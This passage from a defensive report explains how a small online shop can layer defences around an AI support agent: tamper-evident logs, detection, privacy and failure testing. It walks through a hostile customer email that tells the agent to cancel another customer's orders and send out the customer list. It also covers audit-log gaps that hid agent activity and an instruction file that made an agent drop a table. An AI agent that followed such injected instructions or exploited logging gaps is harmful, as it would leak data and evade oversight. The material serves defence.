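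A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in pounds and keep the last two digits. Start from *h*₀ = 11. The first refund is £35, so its hash comes from 7 × 11 + 35 = 112, which gives 12. Later, a dishonest administrator changes the second refund from £62 to £26:

| Record | Original refund | Stored hash | Refund after the edit | Recomputed hash |
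|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £35 | 12 | £35 | 12 |
| 2 | £62 | 46 | £26 | 10 |
| 3 | £20 | 42 | £20 | 90 |

A program that recomputes the chain finds that record 2 should have the hash 10, but the log has 46. If the administrator changes the stored hash to 10 as well, record 3 no longer matches.

The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the second refund to £162 would also give 46. Nobody has published a way to find such a substitute when the hash function is SHA-256.

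The administrator can still replace 46 with 10 and 42 with 90. The whole chain then matches, so the edit is detectable only if somebody else has a copy of the old final hash, 42. The shop could send the latest hash every hour to its accountant, or to write-once storage in an account the administrator doesn't control. The administrator could still rewrite records added since the last copy, so more frequent copies leave fewer records unprotected.

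Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits on a simulated log of 10,000 records. They edited or deleted a record at each of ten positions, and a plain hash chain revealed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last record because their design stores each record's hash in the next record, and nothing follows the last. Sealing records in batches fixed this. They also created forked logs, in which two histories share a beginning and then diverge. The checker detected all of the forks when it had an outside copy of the hashes, but none without one.

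The full system added about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per record, so the shop would store half a megabyte a day if it wrote 1,000 records daily. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the outside copies on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records, but they consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. A blockchain is more useful when two companies are in dispute and haven't agreed on anyone to hold the copies.

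*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format that uses the same kind of chain, with optional digital signatures. Neither a chain nor a signature can reveal an action that nobody logged or a false record that a hijacked harness wrote, but the nightly comparison helps with both. A hash also can't restore a record that someone has destroyed, and a second copy of the log solves that problem.

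### What a log of tool calls misses

A log of tool calls may show what an agent did without showing why. Shah and Kathrotia tested a log that also records each transfer of information between the prompt, the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. These transfers include reading an email, summarising a long conversation and handing a task to another agent.

They ran 240 multi-step tests. Half were clean. The other half contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each.

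| What the log recorded | Violations caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard tracing data (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Every transfer, checked by fixed code | 91.7% | 0% |
| Every transfer, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% |

Writing a record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight types of transfer and 82 microseconds for summaries. Those times exclude the checks that need a model, which are much slower.

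Shah and Kathrotia tested their scheme on six faults that they had planted and had designed it to find. A log of tool calls could hardly reveal that a summary had dropped a rule, because dropping it involves no tool call. The 98.3% result therefore shows that their records contain the evidence needed to find those six faults, but it doesn't predict how many real incidents a company would catch.

If the shop can add only one thing to a basic log of tool calls, it should be the source of each piece of text. With complete records, a program found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. That fell to 48.3% without the fields that trace text to its source, 65.0% without the approvals and the links to the model server's saved state, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of summaries.

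The support agent also has fewer transfers to record. It starts fresh with each email and keeps no long-term memory, so three of the six faults should seldom arise. The other three could still affect the shop: text with a false source, an approval reused after a restore, and a handover that gives another agent too much access.

### When the records were missing

In July 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a company file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user only had to ask for a summary that didn't link to the file. This could happen by accident, but an employee planning to join a competitor could also have used it to read documents unnoticed. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Zack Korman, a startup's chief technology officer, reported the problem after testing a product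 that relied on the log.

Another researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had disclosed the flaw a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and rated it "important", but told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Companies that used Copilot before the fix may have gaps in their logs that they don't know about.

Changes to an agent's settings can go unrecorded too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that Microsoft's agent-building product should have logged but didn't. Someone allowed to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off its conversation logging and published the new version. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously, and the logs would have shown neither the changes nor the conversation. Microsoft fixed the logging in autumn 2025, but it later became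 unreliable again for two of the four kinds of change. By March 2026, Microsoft's engineers still couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog found these gaps by making each change, waiting 24 hours and searching the log. The shop can do the same every month with a test refund, a refused call, a change to the email allowlist and a direct database login. It should repeat the test after every software update, since a gap can reopen.

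Sometimes a product's log doesn't cover the way a company uses it. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance* warned in February 2026 that Anthropic's enterprise records omitted sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced a trial version that includes them, but it still excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. Settings can also leave gaps. In Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026), the team had an audit log for Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, but the log's settings left out what they needed to trace an agent's actions.

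### From evidence to detection in time

To limit harm while it is happening, a program has to check each audit record as it arrives. Even a perfect record of Friday night's refunds, for example, can't help stop any of them if nobody reads it until Monday.

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much warning such checks give. They replayed logs of GPT-4o from the AgentDojo benchmark and applied five general rules, such as requiring approval before any irreversible action. In 1,931 successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7% and never in 29.9%. Early warnings typically came one tool call ahead. That may be a few seconds, so a text message alone would arrive too late, and the alert has to stop the agent automatically, for example by adding a row to the shop's `stops` table.

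The rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, and on 79.2% of those involving banking. At 29.3%, the shop's 200 emails a day would produce nearly 60 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them. The main cause was that the benchmark logs had no approvals or timestamps, so a rule about unapproved payments flagged every payment. With the fields in the shop's record, a rule could ignore approved payments.

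The most useful alerts concern events that almost never happen in normal work:

- a login as `support_agent` from any machine except the broker's;
- a refund or email that appears in one log but not in the others;
- a change to the policy rules, the email allowlist or the logging settings;
- several refused calls in one session, or any attempt to use an administrator's login;
- no new records for 15 minutes during working hours;
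- a hash that doesn't match.

The first two alerts may mean that money or data is already leaving, so they should stop the agent's writes and notify the person on duty. The others can go to an engineer the same day, but a broken hash or a logging change should go to someone who doesn't administer the log. Each alert needs a named reader and a written first step, such as "cancel the login, then call the payment company".

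*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) includes the time taken to contain an attack as a measure of an agent's security. The shop could measure this from the first harmful action until the broker refuses the next one. Tracking it would show whether the alerts shorten incidents.

Someone from finance could also read 20 random cases a week. This would reveal common faults, such as wrong delivery dates, but would usually miss rare ones. If one email in 1,000 leaks data, a sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including such an email.

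### The log as a store of private data

An audit log that copies every email and query result soon contains most of the data the shop tried to protect. Anyone who can read it can bypass the column grants and row policies on the original tables. The log can also expose other agents to an attack. If an engineer asks another agent to investigate an incident, that agent will read the hostile email in the log, so it should treat the log as untrusted text and have no tools that can write to databases or send email.

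The shop can keep most private data out of the main log by recording identifiers and hashes there and storing the full text separately, encrypted. Anthropic's audit log export similarly identifies chats by number and omits their titles and content, which the account's primary owner has to export separately.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short or predictable value. There are only a billion possible UK mobile numbers beginning with 07, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers, because an outsider can't check guesses against them without the secret key. The log shouldn't contain passwords or reset links in any form.

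Separating the content also makes deletion possible. If the hash chain covers only a fingerprint of each email, the shop can erase an email at a customer's request and the chain still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so an auditor investigating three records can receive three keys and read nothing else. But a program can recreate those keys from a shared key for the whole batch. To erase a record by destroying its key, the shop must first save the keys it still needs, then destroy or replace the shared key too.

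The shop has to decide how long to keep each part of the log. It might keep the full text for 90 days and the identifiers for two years. If a customer reports a leak after six months, the shop could still work out which records the agent read and who received the email, but not what the email contained. Keeping the full text longer would help that investigation but expose more customers if somebody stole the log. Anthropic's export covers only the past 180 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to save copies regularly.

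## Do the layers fail independently, and how can the whole be tested?

The shop now has eight layers around its support agent, but any one attack has to get past only some of them, and a single fault can disable several. A hostile email and an honest mistake face quite different obstacles.

### One hostile email, layer by layer

The attacker once bought a candle and is customer 611 in the shop's records. They use the contact form to complain about a late parcel and add a paragraph telling the assistant to cancel customer 318's open orders, starting with order 5190, and to email the full customer list to `audit@list-check.example`. Suppose the shop has since added a `cancel_order` function, built like `refund_order`, and the model follows all the instructions.

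1. The model asks the database for every customer's name and address. The row policies return one row, the attacker's own. The model can still read what staff have written about customer 611, perhaps including a neighbour's phone number.
2. The model's login can't write, so a direct UPDATE fails. The model can still propose a call to `cancel_order`.
3. The policy check refuses that call, because the ticket is a delivery question and those don't need cancellations. If the attacker picks "cancel an order" from the form's menu, the check allows the call, since the email names order 5190. The function then rejects it because the order isn't customer 611's. The attacker can cancel only their own orders.
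4. The confirmation gate holds the reply, because free-text answers to complaints need approval. A careless approver might release it.
5. The mail gateway has no way to use the outside address, because the email tool doesn't accept one. It sends the reply to the address on customer 611's record, which is the attacker's inbox. The neighbour's number gets there too unless the scanner holds it.
6. The rate limits do nothing. The attack needs a few calls and one email, and one email can carry a whole customer list.
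7. A backup could restore cancelled orders, but it couldn't recall a list.
8. The audit log records the refused calls, and several refusals in one session alert an engineer.

Fewer than eight defences protect the customer list. Suppose an engineer lets the harness log in as the owner of the tables, which turns off the row policies without raising an error. The model then reads every customer's details. The policy check should refuse the reply, because the agent has read other customers' rows. If that rule also has a bug, only the scanner and the approver can stop the list from leaving, because the gateway would deliver it to the attacker's registered address.

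### An honest mistake

The shop's staff use another agent to change order statuses in bulk. A manager asks it to mark Tuesday's courier run as returned, meaning the run of 10 November. The agent picks the run of 3 November and proposes to change 58 orders that customers received a week ago. The shop's software sends each customer a template email when a parcel comes back.

| Layer | What happens to the mistake |
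|---|---|
| Database role | Permits it, because this agent's job is to change statuses |
| Separate credentials | Delay it until someone approves, then allow it |
| Policy check | Permits it, unless a rule compares the orders with a run number the manager supplied |
| Confirmation gate | Holds it; the approver can catch it if the preview shows dispatch dates |
| Email allowlist | Permits the emails, which go to the addresses on record |
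| Rate limit | Holds most of the emails, because 58 at once empty the bucket |
| Backup | Supplies the 58 old statuses |
| Audit log | Lists the orders to correct and the customers to write to |

The database role provided most of the protection against the hostile email but provides none here. The preview, the held emails, the backup and the log matter much more. If the shop tested its layers only with prompt injection, it might decide that the backup was a waste of money.

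Chu divides an agent's system into seven levels, from the model up to the company's governance, and argues that a control at one level can't detect an attack at another. The database role, for example, can't recognise a hostile email. But it can prevent the theft without detecting the attack, because it returns only one row whatever the reason for the query.

### The arithmetic of several layers

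The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose three layers stand between an attack and the harm, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that all three fail is then roughly

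0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0107

That is about one time in 93, eleven times the rate if the layers failed independently. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth layer would reduce the failure rate from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.59%.

Layers can also fail together even if they share no components, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 90% of hostile emails are crude and 10% are skilful, and each layer misses 5% of the crude ones and 55% of the skilful ones. Each layer then misses 10% of hostile emails overall, but 1.7% get past all three layers, which is 17 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

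In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An attacker makes this worse by looking for such inputs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that defences aimed at a single kind of attack "rarely compose".

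### Causes the layers share

The shop can look for common causes by asking what each layer depends on.

| Shared cause | What fails with it | How the shop can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator credential | Database permissions, backups and audit log | Give each its own administrator and login |
| One model as both agent and judge | The agent's judgement and the check on it | Use fixed rules, or a different model that never sees the hostile text |
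| One proxy that enforces several rules | Policy check, email allowlist and rate limits | Enforce permissions in the database and recipients at the gateway |
| One tired approver | Every held refund, reply and bulk change | Send fewer requests, and rotate the staff who answer them |
| One customer number | Row policies, ownership checks and policy rules | Require a website login before any change |

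The row policies, the `cancel_order` function and the policy check all compare records with the customer number that the harness attached to the ticket, a shared dependency that is easy to miss. If the attacker forges customer 318's email address and the harness accepts it, all three treat the attacker as customer 318, and the cancellation goes through. The attacker wouldn't need prompt injection. Any reply goes to the real customer 318, who may complain in time for staff to reopen the order.

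A second model is a popular check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, recommends a secondary agent that compares new tasks with policy, and redundant agents that check each other's outputs. It doesn't recommend running them on different models. If they share a model, one persuasive email may fool them all. Different models often make the same mistakes too, which limits the protection they add. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

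A single proxy keeps all the rules in one place, but it shouldn't replace database permissions. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company Eve Security. The programming agent Cursor loaded a small file of instructions for closing tickets, and a line in the file made it drop a table of insurance claims. Migdal recommends a proxy that checks every operation, rather than spreading control across "IAM roles and service-account scopes", meaning the permissions of separate identities. A proxy can connect the dropped table to the instruction file, which a database can't do. But a database role that didn't own the table would also have prevented the loss, even with the proxy down.

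### Swiss cheese and normal accidents

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, such as the GitLab engineer's mistaken deletion. Others are latent conditions, which may exist for years before they matter, such as GitLab's broken backup program.

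Christodorescu and colleagues listed the security principles that each of 11 real attacks on agents violated. Most violated at least two, and an attack on Microsoft Copilot violated three. This fits Reason's model, though we can't tell from successful attacks how often a single sound layer was enough to stop one.

One management failure, such as GitLab's untested backups, can open holes in several slices of the Swiss cheese model. Reason's account of these latent conditions suggests caution about multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which people are tempted to do because the drawing makes the slices look separate.

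In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He objected to adding safeguards because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit after a zirconium plate, which the builders had added late in the project as a safety measure, broke loose and blocked the coolant.

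Perrow also thought that safeguards encourage people to take risks. Ship captains with radar went faster in fog, and some collided anyway. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who applied these ideas to nuclear weapons, pointed out that guards may relax when they know others are on duty.

The shop's layers have similar side effects. Its credential broker can create database logins, its log holds copies of private emails, and strangers can use its automatic stop to block refunds. By leaving disk snapshots off, GitLab showed the false confidence Perrow had in mind.

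Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. These organisations practise all day and spend heavily on safety, so an online shop can't count on the same result.

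Perrow's argument is a strong objection to adding many sophisticated monitors but a fairly weak one to removing permissions, so the shop can answer it more directly through its choice of layers. Revoking the DELETE privilege removes a way for the agent to do damage without adding a running part that could break. A delay on deletions loosens the coupling by giving people time to react. A second model brings its own prompt, credentials and failures, so it should have to prevent much more harm to justify adding it.

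### How to test the whole

Some faults show up on paper. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Leveson's work on system safety. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part, and asks how each command could lead to a loss. For the shop's automatic stop, the questions would be:

- What if it doesn't come, because the monitor is down?
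- What if it comes when nothing is wrong, such as during a courier strike?
- What if it comes too late, after the refunds have gone out?
- What if someone ends it too soon, without looking at the refunds that caused it?

The other tests need a full copy of the system, with invented customers, a dummy payment service and a mail server that delivers nothing.

#### Switch off one layer at a time

The shop runs the same attacks and mistakes with every layer on, then repeats them with each layer off in turn, which takes nine rounds for eight layers. If harm occurs with one layer off, the shop was relying on that layer alone. For example, the customer list should stay safe with the row policies off, because the policy check refuses the reply. If the list gets out, the rule in that check doesn't work, which nobody would have noticed with the row policies on.

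If switching off a layer changes nothing, another layer may be catching the same failures, or the layer may never have worked. Switching layers off in pairs helps to tell these apart, and eight layers have only 28 pairs. The shop should also switch off at once everything that a single cause would disable, such as every control that the administrator's password can change.

#### Assume the attacker controls the model

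Dehghantanha writes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The simplest way to test the system under this assumption is to replace the model with a tester who has the same tools and can make any calls they like.

In one customer's session, the tester should be able to read that customer's record, obtain refunds of up to £100 on that customer's orders, and propose replies to that customer. An attacker who altered the agent's standing instructions could control every session, so a tester who does the same should be able to reach the daily refund cap of £1,500 and write to up to 60 customers an hour, provided the approvers release the messages. A layer has failed if the tester can do anything worse than this in either case.

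The result doesn't depend on which model the shop uses, so it stays valid after a model upgrade if the tools and permissions stay the same. It also avoids the problem, raised by the six agencies, that a model may behave differently during evaluation.

This test shows how much harm is possible but not how likely it is. To estimate the likelihood, the shop has to put the real model back and let skilled people attack it, which is called red teaming. NIST, the US standards institute, ran experiments on agent hijacking and concluded that such tests need to adapt, because red teaming can find new weaknesses in a system that already resists the known attacks.

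Some attacks also take weeks. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks whose effects build up across sessions. The shop can make a small one by planting a hostile sentence in `support_notes` and opening a new ticket for the same customer a week later.

#### Practise the recovery

The restore drill is more useful if it starts with a realistic attack. The tester announces that someone has stolen the database administrator's password, and staff may not use anything that the password opens. The shop measures how long it takes to stop the agent's writes, correct the orders and list the affected customers. If staff can reach the backups only with the stolen password, the drill has revealed a common cause of failure. Before anyone switches the agent back on, the tester should repeat the attack that got through.

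#### Count the harmless work that gets blocked

False alarms add up across layers. If five layers each wrongly stop 2% of harmless emails, and they stop different ones, they stop

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

of them, or about 19 of the shop's 200 emails a day. The shop can measure its own figure by replaying a thousand old tickets whose correct outcome it knows. It should count the results for each kind of ticket, because an average can hide a rule that holds nearly every refund request from customers who don't quote an order number. Staff who lose an hour a day to false alarms will eventually switch something off, probably without telling whoever ran the tests.

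### What official guidance asks for

OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains the list with an example similar to the hostile email. An attacker makes an agent treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then emails the data out, using only permitted tools. The recommended measures include narrow tool permissions, credentials tied to one workflow, rate limits, logs that record sources, and regular red teaming.

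Sotiropoulos also recommends approval for each action. That would mean 240 requests a day at the shop, and approvers tend to miss more problems as the number of requests grows.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) bases its list on incidents and the judgement of many experts. It matches most of the ten risks with a named case, such as EchoLeak. These cases show that the risks are real, but not how common they are or how well the measures work. The list puts the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", a label that draws attention to the agent's character rather than its permissions.

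In their May 2026 guidance, the six cyber agencies recommend overlapping controls, minimal privileges, human approval of high-impact actions, and logs that agents can't write to. They say system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices and illustrates the risks with invented scenarios. It doesn't measure how much any practice helps, so a small company can't tell which to adopt first. The agencies share Perrow's concern about tightly coupled parts, but many of their recommendations would add more such parts.

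They write that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

US standards for agents are still in preparation. In January 2026, NIST asked companies for case studies and ways to measure the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI, but the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals in October. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term.) On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

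*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is more practical. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. Its ten voluntary practices include checking that monitors work and verifying containment before an agent resumes. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. An agent using a password it found could therefore count if it acted on its own initiative, but the hostile email would not.

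| Guidance | What it asks for | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent list, as Sotiropoulos explains it | Narrow tools, approvals, rate limits, logs, red teaming | Named incidents and expert review |
| The six agencies' advice, led by the Australian Signals Directorate | Overlapping layers, least privilege, human approval, low-risk uses | Invented scenarios, no measured effects |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Working monitors, evidence collection, verified containment | Existing cybersecurity standards |
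| NIST's draft classification | Shared names for attacks and defences | A literature review, expert interviews and its own research |

The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this advice rules out the shop's agent, which reads home addresses and pays out money. The agencies recommend introducing agents in stages, so the shop's agent could start by answering delivery questions from templates, while staff handle refunds. The shop could let the agent issue small refunds once it had passed the tests above, and withdraw that permission if it failed a later test.
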